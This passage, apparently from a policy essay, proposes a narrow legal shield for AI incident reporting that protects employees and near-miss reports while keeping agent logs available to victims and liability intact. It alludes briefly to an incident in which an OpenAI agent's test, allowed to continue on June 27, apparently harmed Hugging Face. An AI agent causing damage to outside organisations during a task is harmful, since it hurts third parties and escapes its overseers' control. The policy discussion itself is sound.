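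A narrower protection would avoid most of these problems. The law could protect employees who report incidents, and reports of near misses that harmed nobody, while leaving companies liable for actual damage. It could shield the text of a report but not the logs behind it, so a victim could still obtain the transcript of what the agent did. It could also withdraw the protection from a company that had not told the organisations its model affected. Under such a rule, the engineers who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 could explain their reasons to a reviewer without risking their jobs, and Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI.
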